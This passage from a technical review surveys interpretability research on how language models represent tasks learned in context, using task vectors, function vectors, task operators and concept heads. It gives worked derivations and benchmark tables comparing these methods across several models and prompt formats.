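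Tang and colleagues also argue that the task occupies a small part of the activation. Across 34 relations, they patched activations from prompts with consistent demonstrations into prompts with corrupted ones. Without patching, accuracy was 66.0% with consistent demonstrations and 40.0% with corrupted ones. Patching 73 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy on the corrupted prompts to 60.5%, restoring 78.8% of the difference. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

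But these 73 dimensions may represent the answer rather than the task. The researchers chose them from layer 30, near the end of the network, for their relationship to the model's output vectors for the correct answers. Both prompts also had the same query, so dimensions that encoded "Paris" would pass this test as easily as dimensions that encoded "name the capital". The result shows that the information needed for the answer is compact at that layer, but it is weak evidence that the information about the inferred task is compact too.

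### How training produces task representations

Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified model, a single-head transformer that must identify which of two tasks a prompt demonstrates. They proved that the best solution, if it beats chance, gives clear demonstrations more attention than ambiguous ones whenever a prompt contains both. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution, which real training may not do.

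Links between demonstrations also help small models trained from scratch. Bakalova and colleagues trained transformers to infer linear functions from examples, with some of the links missing throughout training. Shallow models made much larger errors when the demonstrations had to stay separate, so at least in this setting, training cannot easily make up for missing links. Links between outputs removed most or all of the extra error.

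Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested whether task vectors form in small transformers. They trained a three-layer model on linear functions, then moved an activation from a prompt with demonstrations into one without. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, so the activation encoded the function, though less accurately than the demonstrations did. Attention in the second layer suggests a running update, in which each output position combines its own information with that of the previous output. Gemma 2 has similar links between neighbouring outputs, alongside the final gathering step.

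These task vectors formed only when no separator stood between input and output. In large models, by contrast, researchers usually find them at the arrow that separates the two. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models use the arrow's meaning as an anchor, while a small model trained on numbers has not learned what the arrow means. A model can also learn in context without forming one clear task vector. In deeper models, the task information spread over several layers, and the vector extracted from an eight-layer model was nearly useless even though the model could do the task from demonstrations.

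Training can also encourage such a vector directly. Yang and colleagues added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = error with demonstrations + error on a new query with only the task vector

With this term, an eight-layer model's task vectors worked almost as well as demonstrations if they formed in a middle or late layer. The model also performed equally well or better on several kinds of prompt that differed from its training prompts.

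Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied how encoding a task and acting on it develop together. They trained a 12-layer transformer on functions of 16 numbers, only four of which affected the output. These four were always one of four possible groups, and knowing which group made the function much easier to infer. Early in training, the activations for all four groups overlapped, and the model treated every problem as 16-dimensional. As the activations for one group separated from the others, the model began to solve that group's problems as four-dimensional ones. The other groups followed later. Patching in the average activation of a different group raised the error, so the model was using this separation.

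Han and colleagues measured how well a pretrained model's activations identify the task by checking which tasks each activation's ten nearest neighbours came from. They called this measure task decodability. They used two families of similar-looking tasks: finding the first word of a given class, such as the first noun, and applying a logical operation to binary numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, task decodability peaked in the middle layers. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, and decodability and accuracy rose gradually together during the training of OLMo 7B.

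Han and colleagues concluded that earlier layers encode the task and later layers decode it, that is, apply the appropriate procedure. To test this, they fine-tuned either the first or the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B on these tasks. They also tried additional prompting without training.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Word classes: decodability | Word classes: accuracy | Binary operations: decodability | Binary operations: accuracy |
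|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers trained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers trained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Additional prompting | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Training the early layers improved accuracy most, as the account predicts. But it also changes the input to every later layer, so better task encoding may not be the only cause. Training the last layers raised accuracy on binary operations by 40 percentage points without changing how easily the task could be decoded, so applying the task must have been a separate weakness. Additional prompting made the tasks even easier to decode than training the early layers did, but raised accuracy on word classes by only 9 points, so a model can clearly encode which task the demonstrations specify and still be unable to carry it out.

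## Where one vector is not enough

A model can do a task well from demonstrations even when the vector extracted from it does not work on other prompts. This happens with counting, answers that have several parts, rules that run in both directions, and multi-step reasoning. The model may spread the task over several positions, layers and attention patterns, so a single activation captures only part of it.

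### Readable at many tokens, transferable at one

Task vectors usually come from the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, researchers at Google DeepMind also tested other tokens, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their prompts use a question-and-answer layout, so every demonstration contains the same five format tokens: "Q", a colon, a line break, "A" and a second colon.

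At these tokens, they trained a linear probe to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. They also copied the activation to the same token in a zero-shot prompt and checked whether the model then performed the task.

After one complete demonstration, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at nearly every format token. Some of this accuracy could come from vocabulary, since a prompt about countries contains different words from one about fruit, but the probes also did well on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list or choosing its last word.

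Copying the activation worked at far fewer tokens. For most tasks, it restored the model's ability only at the second colon, directly before the answer, and accuracy was close to zero at the other tokens. The few partial successes at other tokens probably came from tasks whose answer can begin with the first word of the question, such as choosing the first of five words.

The models therefore seem to form a transferable task state at the colon before each answer, rather than building up one state and keeping it. The state is missing at the format tokens of the next question and forms again at the next colon. A monitor could read the task at many positions, but an intervention has to use one where the state is transferable.

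The difference between the tokens is partial. Patching activations from the first colon, which comes before the question, into the second colon partly restored some tasks. In Gemma 3 27B, probes trained only on the other four format tokens also identified the task at the second colon. Their accuracy was 100% for most tasks and about 75–80% for list tasks, where guessing would give 6%. The task information is evidently similar at all five tokens, and the second colon must have something more that lets the model use it.

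For 12 of the 14 tasks, the vectors at the second colon improved as the number of demonstrations rose, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, such as "snake, gold, indigo", which contains two colours. The models themselves got much better at counting with more demonstrations, but even with 32, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy in all three sizes of Gemma 3.

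Giving the position of the colour in a similar list caused no such problem. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results. If so, a vector injected after the list may come too late, because the model has already processed the words without any signal that it should count. But the nature of the task can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen3 models also had trouble with English-to-French translation and with choosing the first of five words, while Gemma 3 handled both.

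### Answers with several parts

The same researchers combined different tasks in one prompt. For the input "upper, Greece, artists", the right answer was "lower, Athens, artistes", which combines an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The vector from the colon before the answer transferred only the first task.

They then looked at the commas inside the answer. When they patched in the activation from the matching comma of a prompt with demonstrations, accuracy on the next part of the answer was 20–46%, depending on the model. Accuracy on later parts stayed below 2%. Patching the colon's activation into the commas had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to prepare each part of the answer just before producing it. The comma vectors still did worse than vectors for the same tasks done separately, and the researchers suspect that the colon and the comma each hold some of the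 information about a part.

One vector can support a longer answer when the answer's parts are related. In some tasks that applied the same operation to three words or rearranged a whole list, the vector at the colon was enough for the model to continue past the first word.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They took 3,096 instructions from a public dataset and had language models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each. They extracted task vectors from prompts with six demonstrations, injected them into zero-shot prompts, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 10. Its scores agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 50.

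The vectors did poorly on average. In Llama 3 8B, the mean mark for correctness was below 3 at every layer. Marks for giving the right type of answer were consistently higher, so a vector often conveyed that the task called for a category, for example, but not which category was right.

Vectors worked best on tasks that needed a single transformation. With a vector, the model turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water" and classified "World Cup football results" as sports. When the task was to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with a vector only repeated the three words in various orders, although it labelled each one correctly when given demonstrations. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern and failed on tasks such as sorting lists and classifying several items.

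Tikhonov and colleagues considered two explanations for these failures. The vector might contain all the necessary information but too much noise, or some of the information might be elsewhere. To test these, they had Llama 3 8B extract three facts from descriptions of cars and write them in a fixed format, such as {"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}. They compared the usual vector from the arrow with activations from inside the last demonstration's answer, each taken from the position corresponding to the token the model had to produce next. The table shows the average probability of the correct token over 100 descriptions.

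| Next token | No vector | Arrow vector | Matching activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The arrow vector had almost no effect, while the matching activations had a large one. In one case, the demonstration was about a green car and the new description was about a gray one. The activation just before "green" made the model write "gray", so it must encode something like "now give the colour" rather than the word "green".

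These results favour the second explanation, that the information is elsewhere. But the comparison leaves out the opening bracket, which directly follows the arrow and is the token the arrow vector would most likely affect. The matching activations also had an advantage because they were injected anew for every token.

### Rules that run in both directions

A vector can also fail when the answer is a single letter. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the rule is to switch each letter's case, so the answer is "d". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* predicts that a task vector will fail here because it conjectures that an injected vector acts as one blended demonstration.

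The argument uses a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the step that turns match scores into weights adding up to one. If inputs and outputs are vectors, such a model in effect builds a matrix from the demonstrations and multiplies the query by it. Apart from a constant factor, the matrix is

W = Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

Each term y_i x_iᵀ maps a query q to y_i (x_i · q), the output of demonstration i scaled by how well its input matches the query. With several demonstrations, different queries can therefore produce different outputs.

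A task vector combines the demonstrations before this step. With weights β_i, the blended input is x̄ = Σ β_i x_i and the blended output is ȳ = Σ β_i y_i. The matrix is then

W̄ = ȳ x̄ᵀ, so W̄q = ȳ (x̄ · q)

Whatever the query, the result is a multiple of the same vector ȳ. A matrix with this property has rank one.

A small example shows why this is a problem for switching case. Let x = (1, 0) stand for "a" and y = (0, 1) for "A". The rule has to send x to y and y to x. Only one 2×2 matrix does this (a semicolon marks the start of a new row):

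S = (0 1; 1 0)

Two separate demonstrations, "a → A" and "A → a", produce exactly this matrix:

y xᵀ + x yᵀ = (0 0; 1 0) + (0 1; 0 0) = (0 1; 1 0)

Blending them with equal weights gives x̄ = ȳ = (½, ½), and the matrix becomes

W̄ = (¼ ¼; ¼ ¼)

It sends both "a" and "A" to (¼, ¼), which favours neither case. The model outputs the right letter, but gets the case right only by chance.

Other weights don't help, because no rank-one matrix equals S. Any rank-one matrix can be written as (a₁b₁ a₁b₂; a₂b₁ a₂b₂). For this to equal S, a₁b₂ and a₂b₁ must both be 1, so none of the four numbers can be zero. But a₁b₁ must also be 0, which is impossible when neither a₁ nor b₁ is zero.

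A rank-one matrix can still handle a two-way task, but only if each output equals its input, as in copying, or is its exact negative. All outputs of such a matrix lie on one line, so if it sends x to y and y to x, then y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is either 1 or −1. The researchers connect the negative case with antonyms.

They tested these predictions on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. Each cell gives accuracy with the full prompt, then with the task vector.

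| Task | One direction | Opposite direction | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
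| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

Switching case gives the clearest result. The model made no mistakes with the full prompt, and the vector worked well for either direction alone, but it was right only 55% of the time when the two directions were mixed. With the vector, the model could find the right letter but could not reliably tell which case to use, as predicted. For French, the model was right only 54% of the time even with the full prompt, so the vector explains only part of the drop.

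The theory allows two exceptions, copying and antonyms, but antonyms support it less well. The explanation requires the model to represent "sad" as roughly the negative of "happy", yet the two words share a lot, since both are adjectives for moods. A simpler explanation is that "opposite of" is the same relation in both directions, so the model never has to infer the direction.

The proof covers only linear attention. In a real language model, the layers above the injection point can combine the vector with the query in nonlinear ways, so the proof does not rule out a vector that means "switch the case". Yang and colleagues found that the effect of their trained task vectors passes through later layers in a largely linear way, despite the nonlinear steps, which gives the linear analysis some support.

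A task vector also may not be equivalent to one ordinary demonstration. On linguistic tasks such as plurals and past tenses, Llama 13B scored 85.2% with a vector and 56.2% with one demonstration. The vector may act like a blend of several demonstrations, which could be more representative than a single pair, or it may work in some other way.

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should work better. The researchers therefore injected a different vector at every arrow of a prompt with demonstrations, not just at the last one. This raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.5% on two-way tasks with four demonstrations. The gain fits the prediction but is small, and the test is weak because the prompt already contained four ordinary demonstrations.

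### What demonstrations change in an attention head

A fixed vector makes the same change for every query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that demonstrations do something different. Their argument starts from the output of one attention head at one position:

u = Σ_i (e^(s_i) / Z) v_i, with Z = Σ_i e^(s_i)

Here v_i is the information the head can retrieve from position i, and s_i is the match score of that position.

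The positions fall into two groups, those inside the demonstrations and those outside, such as the query. Let Z′ be the part of Z that comes from the positions outside. If the head could attend only to those, its output would be

u′ = Σ_(i outside) (e^(s_i) / Z′) v_i

Multiplying u′ by Z′/Z gives exactly what the outside positions contribute to u. The rest of u comes from the demonstrations, so

u = w u′ + b, with w = Z′/Z and b = Σ_(i inside) (e^(s_i) / Z) v_i

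The demonstrations take attention away from the query, which shrinks u′ by the factor w, and they add their own contribution, b.

For example, suppose a head at the final arrow of "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" attends to four positions, and each v_i is a single number.

| Position | e^(s_i) | v_i |
|---|---|---|
| "dark" | 3 | 2 |
| final arrow | 1 | 6 |
| "cold" | 4 | 5 |
| "down" | 2 | 10 |

Z is 10 and Z′ is 4, so w = 0.4. Without the demonstrations, the output would be u′ = (3 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 4 = 3. The demonstrations contribute b = (4 × 5 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 4. The actual output is therefore u = 0.4 × 3 + 4 = 5.2.

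Now suppose another query has the same w and b, but u′ = 8. Its output with demonstrations is 0.4 × 8 + 4 = 7.2. Replacing its output with the one from the first query gives 5.2, which is too low. Adding the change observed for the first query, 5.2 − 3 = 2.2, gives 8 + 2.2 = 10.2, which is too high. The pair (w, b) gives the correct output for both queries, but no single number does, whether it replaces the output or is added to it.

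The identity is exact, but it only rearranges the definition of attention and holds for any text placed before any query. It becomes informative about a task if w and b stay nearly the same from one query to the next. Xiong and colleagues checked this for three tasks in four models, comparing w and b across 32 prompts for each head at each layer and position. The standard deviation of w was less than a tenth of its mean in 81% of these comparisons, and the b vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosine similarity above 0.9) in 92%.

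Their method, the task operator, stores the average w and b for every head in every layer. It keeps separate averages for each fixed token of the prompt's template, for the words of the query and for the answer the model generates. On a zero-shot prompt, it uses these averages to rescale and shift each head's output. This is only approximate, because it uses averages and the head outputs come from a run without demonstrations.

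The researchers compared this operator with fixed vectors on three reasoning benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table gives percentage accuracy for the two larger models. The last column shows accuracy with the eight demonstrations in the prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
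|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH500 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 21.2 | 22.7 | 19.7 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 37.9 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 28.2 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 23.7 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 26.3 |

Where demonstrations helped a lot, the operator recovered much of the gain and did better than either vector. On MATH500 and GPQA, Llama gained almost nothing from demonstrations, and the operator didn't help either. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the operator reproduces the effect of the demonstrations rather than improving performance in general. The GPQA results are the least secure, because the operator averaged 29.5% in Qwen3 8B across five sets of demonstrations, and guessing among four options would give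 25%.

It is less clear that the operator transfers a way of reasoning. The evaluation stopped the model after 512 tokens and looked for the answer after the words "The answer is". A model that reasoned correctly but worded its conclusion differently, or ran past the limit, would presumably get no credit. Demonstrations show the expected length and wording, so some of the gain may come from matching that format.

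Transfer between benchmarks fits this interpretation. In Qwen3 4B, an operator extracted from GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH500 from 23.6% to 51.2%, the same accuracy as with MATH500's own operator. On GPQA, where the answer must be a letter, the GSM8K operator reached 21.7%, compared with 33.3% for GPQA's own operator. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the operator captures a reusable component of step-by-step reasoning, which would also explain the MATH500 result.

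Simple tasks on sequences of letters are a cleaner test, because every part of the answer depends on the input. When the task was to reverse a sequence, Qwen3 8B scored 67.2% with demonstrations, 60.2% with the operator, 21.1% with a function vector and 9.4% with a task vector. When the task was to remove repeated letters, the scores were 76.6%, 65.6%, 57.0% and 9.4%, in the same order. The function vector's 57.0% shows that a fixed vector can sometimes do reasonably well even on such a task.

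### A vector computed from the query

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, keep a single injection point but compute a new vector for each query. They begin with a stricter standard for what a vector should achieve. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Their measure compares the probabilities of all the permitted labels c, with demonstrations (P_demo) and with the vector (P_vec):

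d = average over queries of Σ_c P_demo(c) · ln(P_demo(c) / P_vec(c))

This measure, d, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 with demonstrations and 0.6 with a vector, and the only other label is "negative". The model's answer is the same in both cases, but d is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Across four existing kinds of vector, accuracy was generally higher when d was lower. Calculating d doesn't require the right answers to the test queries.

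To reduce d, Kwon and colleagues try to reproduce the final-layer activation that the demonstrations would have caused. If h is the activation at the last token for a query alone, and h_demo is the activation with demonstrations, the ideal vector for that query is h_demo − h. They estimate it from h alone:

v = W h

They fit the matrix W by regression on 256 unlabelled queries, each run with and without the demonstrations. A new query then needs only one extra matrix multiplication. The table compares this choice of v with simpler and more complex ones in Llama 3.1 8B, with results averaged over eight classification datasets.

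| How v depends on the query | Accuracy | d |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (constant vector) | 55.7% | 0.694 |
| Linearly | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| Through a small two-layer network | 77.7% | 0.132 |

The constant vector lowered the model's score below the 63.5% it reached without any vector. With demonstrations, the model scored 82.7%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the vector has to depend on the query.

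That conclusion is safest for the final layer, where no later layer can combine a fixed vector with the query. Adding a fixed vector there shifts each label's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the query. Ordinary task vectors are also fixed, but they are added at an earlier layer, and they scored 70.8% in the same model. A query-dependent vector therefore beats a well-placed fixed one by closer to 5 points than 20, at least in this model. In Llama 2 13B, the linear method beat the best alternative by 9.2 points.

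### Where the rest of the task is

An extracted vector can fail even if a better single vector exists. The Google DeepMind study patched one token at one layer, and searched only every third layer in the smaller Gemma 3 models and every sixth in the largest. Its function vectors may have failed in Gemma 3 only because they were too weak compared with the activations already there. Yang and colleagues' trained vectors beat extracted ones on the same datasets, so the extraction method was the limit there, not the use of a single vector.

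For other tasks, there is more direct evidence that the information is spread out. Xiong and colleagues distinguished three kinds of position: the fixed tokens of the template, the words of the query ("content") and the generated answer ("output"). In Qwen3 4B, they applied their operator to only some of these kinds at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Positions adjusted | Translation | Reversing a sequence | Removing repeats |
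|---|---|---|---|
| Template, content and output | 67.2 | 39.1 | 17.2 |
| Template and content | 66.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Template and output | 67.2 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Template only | 67.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

The template tokens, which include the token just before the answer where task vectors come from, were enough for translating single words. Reversing a sequence depended most on adjusting the words of the query. If the model needs to process the query differently from the start, a vector injected after the query comes too late. Removing repeats depended more on the output, where the model has to keep track of the letters it has already written.

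The task is also spread over layers. When Xiong and colleagues kept only the most important 1% of the combinations of layer and position, accuracy on the three letter-sequence tasks fell to nearly zero in almost every case. Keeping about 20% recovered nearly all of the operator's accuracy at reversing sequences and converting them to upper case. In Qwen3 8B, keeping 20% even raised accuracy at removing repeats from 65.6% to 82.8%, so some of the adjustments must have been interfering with the task.

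Changes in attention matter too. At the template positions, translation accuracy was 67.2% with both w and b, but 0% with either one alone, even after the researchers re-estimated the remaining one. The factor w reflects how much attention a head still gives to the query, and adding a vector alone cannot reproduce its effect on the head's output. Using a single vector can still partly work, since an ordinary task vector injected at one layer reached 43.8% on the same task. Adding b at every layer without the matching w may therefore itself reduce accuracy.

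A more elaborate intervention can also succeed without matching what the model does with demonstrations, because it can give the model an ability that the demonstrations do not. Kwon and colleagues extended their method to transfer vectors from Qwen2.5 72B to Qwen2.5 7B. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, the transferred vectors raised the 7B model's accuracy to 90.2%, compared with 66.5% with its own vectors and 76.0% with demonstrations in its prompt.

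## Whether the same task asked differently gives the same representation

The vectors discussed so far mostly come from lists of demonstrations, but a prompt can also state a task in words. A model answers "Cairo" both to "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt" and to a list of countries and their capitals that ends with "Egypt", though the prompts share only the query. It might form the same "name the capital" representation for both, or two different ones that lead to the same answer.

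Researchers have compared prompts that ask for the same task in different formats by checking whether the same attention heads matter for both, whether the resulting vectors are similar, and whether a vector from one format works in the other. Heads and vectors can differ a great deal between formats, yet vectors often transfer between them.

### Demonstrations and instructions

The usual search for function-vector heads relies on shuffled labels, but an instruction such as "Create an opposing term" has no labels to shuffle. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) instead used text that is similar to the instruction in length and probability but doesn't describe the task. They used random-looking strings of tokens, openings of encyclopedia sentences ("Based in Toledo,") and instructions for other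 tasks ("Change to past state"). They kept the rest of the method the same.

They applied it to 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. A larger model wrote the instructions, and they kept the five that worked best for each task. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

The vectors worked much better in models that had gone through post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions. But vectors from post-trained models worked nearly as well in several of the corresponding base models. Those base models could evidently carry out a task once they had the vector, so post-training may mainly improve how a model derives the task from an instruction.

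Davidson and colleagues compared the top 20 heads for demonstrations with the top 20 for instructions. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Two random sets of 20 from those 1,024 would share 20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is small but far above chance. The demonstration heads had two to five times as much effect on average as the instruction heads, which suggests that models use more heads to follow an instruction.

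Injecting both vectors usually worked better than injecting either alone, as one would expect if each carried information the other lacked. But injecting two vectors also makes a larger change than injecting one, and in some models injecting the same vector twice worked about as well.

The researchers also built mixed vectors, combining the heads selected for one kind of prompt with activations recorded on the other. All did worse than ordinary vectors, but instruction heads with demonstration activations usually did better than the reverse. They concluded that learning from demonstrations is more basic to the models, and that instructions draw on heads with a minor role in that learning.

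The effects of individual heads support this less clearly. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, instruction heads raised the probability of the right answer on demonstration prompts by 0.0037, which is 25% of the 0.0147 increase from demonstration heads. On instruction prompts, demonstration heads raised it by 0.0019, which is 28% of the 0.0067 increase from instruction heads. The percentage was also larger for demonstration heads in the other three models with this comparison.

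### Different heads for the same instruction

Even a small overlap between the heads found for two prompts doesn't show that the prompts produce different task representations, because one set of prompts can yield two quite different sets of heads. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) studied instructions in three post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They traced the score of the right answer backwards through the network to find the heads that relied most on the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". This method processed about 500 times as many prompts per minute as patching each head in turn.

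The new method mostly found different heads from those that patching selects for the same instructions. When each method chose a separate set of heads for every task, the resulting vectors were about equally accurate. When each used one set for all tasks, the new method did better, by up to 19 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues used only one method, so the low overlap they found does come from the difference in prompts, but their two sets of heads might still carry much the same information.

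Pham and colleagues also found that instruction vectors worked up to 16 points better when they added each head's output at its own layer instead of adding the sum of all the outputs at one layer. Todd and colleagues had found that this made little difference with demonstrations. The difference between the two results fits the idea that models process instructions more diffusely than demonstrations.

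A more direct test is to move the outputs of the same heads between prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that some heads matter in several prompt styles. Patching their outputs from a prompt in one style into a prompt in another recovered between about 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task did not have this effect, even though that task used some of the same heads. Different prompts therefore share a signal that accounts for most of the performance on some tasks but very little on others.

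### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

An antonym task can also be a multiple-choice question, with "unveil" followed by four options and the letter for "conceal" as the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compared function vectors from multiple-choice prompts with those from open-ended prompts in English and in French or Spanish. The comparison covered seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, and four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

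Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation had a cosine similarity close to zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had a mean similarity of 0.90 when the prompts used the same type of question. The direction of a function vector therefore mostly reflects how the prompt asks the question. The pattern remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself, so it isn't just due to answering with a letter instead of a word.

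To find a more stable representation, the researchers looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not the format. They recorded each head's output on 1,050 prompts and calculated the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts. A head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a list that has a 1 for every pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair.

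Suppose a model is asked for antonyms and for plurals, each with an open-ended prompt and a multiple-choice prompt. Head A responds to the relation (antonym or plural), and head B responds to the format.

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plural open, plural choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
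| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym choice, plural choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open, plural choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym choice, plural open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Head A scores 1 and head B scores −0.5. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. These are almost never function-vector heads. In the real models, concept vectors clustered by relation, though vectors from prompts of the same type still resembled each other somewhat.

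The researchers tested both kinds of vector on prompts with three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French pairs, then a query. Given the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally assigns a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and only 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers added an antonym vector from each format to see whether it would restore the antonym task. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

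| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" presumably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore conveyed both the relation and the language, while the multiple-choice vector mainly conveyed that an answer begins with a bracket. Across relations and models, function vectors generally had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't.

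Concept vectors had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts. They seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt, but not to introduce one. The prompt also determines the output language. In a version of the test with Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations, concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the Spanish antonym more probable.

### The same effect from a different vector

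Function vectors can be nearly orthogonal across formats, yet Todd and colleagues found that theirs worked in unfamiliar templates. These findings are compatible because cosine similarity compares whole vectors, while a vector's effect depends on the parts that later layers use.

Suppose the later layers respond only to the sum of a vector's two components. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce a response of 1, although they are orthogonal. If the later layers instead respond only to the second component, (10, 1) and (10, −1) produce opposite responses despite a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity of two vectors therefore doesn't determine whether they cause the same behaviour.

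Patching between prompt formats in a real model shows that function-vector heads help to cause the answer across formats, but the evidence is weak when the target is a multiple-choice prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that patching a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, and patching from French prompts raised it by up to 0.41. Patching from open-ended English into multiple-choice prompts raised it by at most 0.02. The heads with the strongest effects included function-vector heads in every combination of formats and never included concept heads.

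Rewording an open-ended prompt does less harm. Nadaf extracted vectors from eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tested each vector on the other seven. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy for antonyms was 74% on both the original template and the others. It dropped from 89% to 79% for past tenses and from 83% to 66% for translation into Spanish. Across all six models, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted whether one template's vector would work in the other template, explaining at most 1.1% of the variation beyond what the task explained. These results may overstate the transfer somewhat, because every template names the task.

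Nobody has established what concept heads do in an ordinary run. They might recognise the task so that function-vector heads can carry it out, or they might be a backup that the model rarely needs.

### Finding a negation and what it negates

An abstract task representation should also apply to new combinations of words. Someone who understands "the cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "the dog didn't chase the cat", an ability philosophers and linguists call systematicity. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested models for this ability on sentences from product and service reviews. In "I do not call customer service often", for example, the model had to find either the negation word, "not", or its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. They asked for the scope in four formats and compared the models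 with simple heuristics. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten demonstrations.

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 4B | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym of a word | 64.5 | 65.1 | – |
| Find the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Mark each token as inside or outside | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

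Qwen3 copied out the scope correctly in 76% of cases but named its last word correctly in only 33%, although a correct copy contains that word. The answer format greatly affects accuracy, even when the underlying question is the same.

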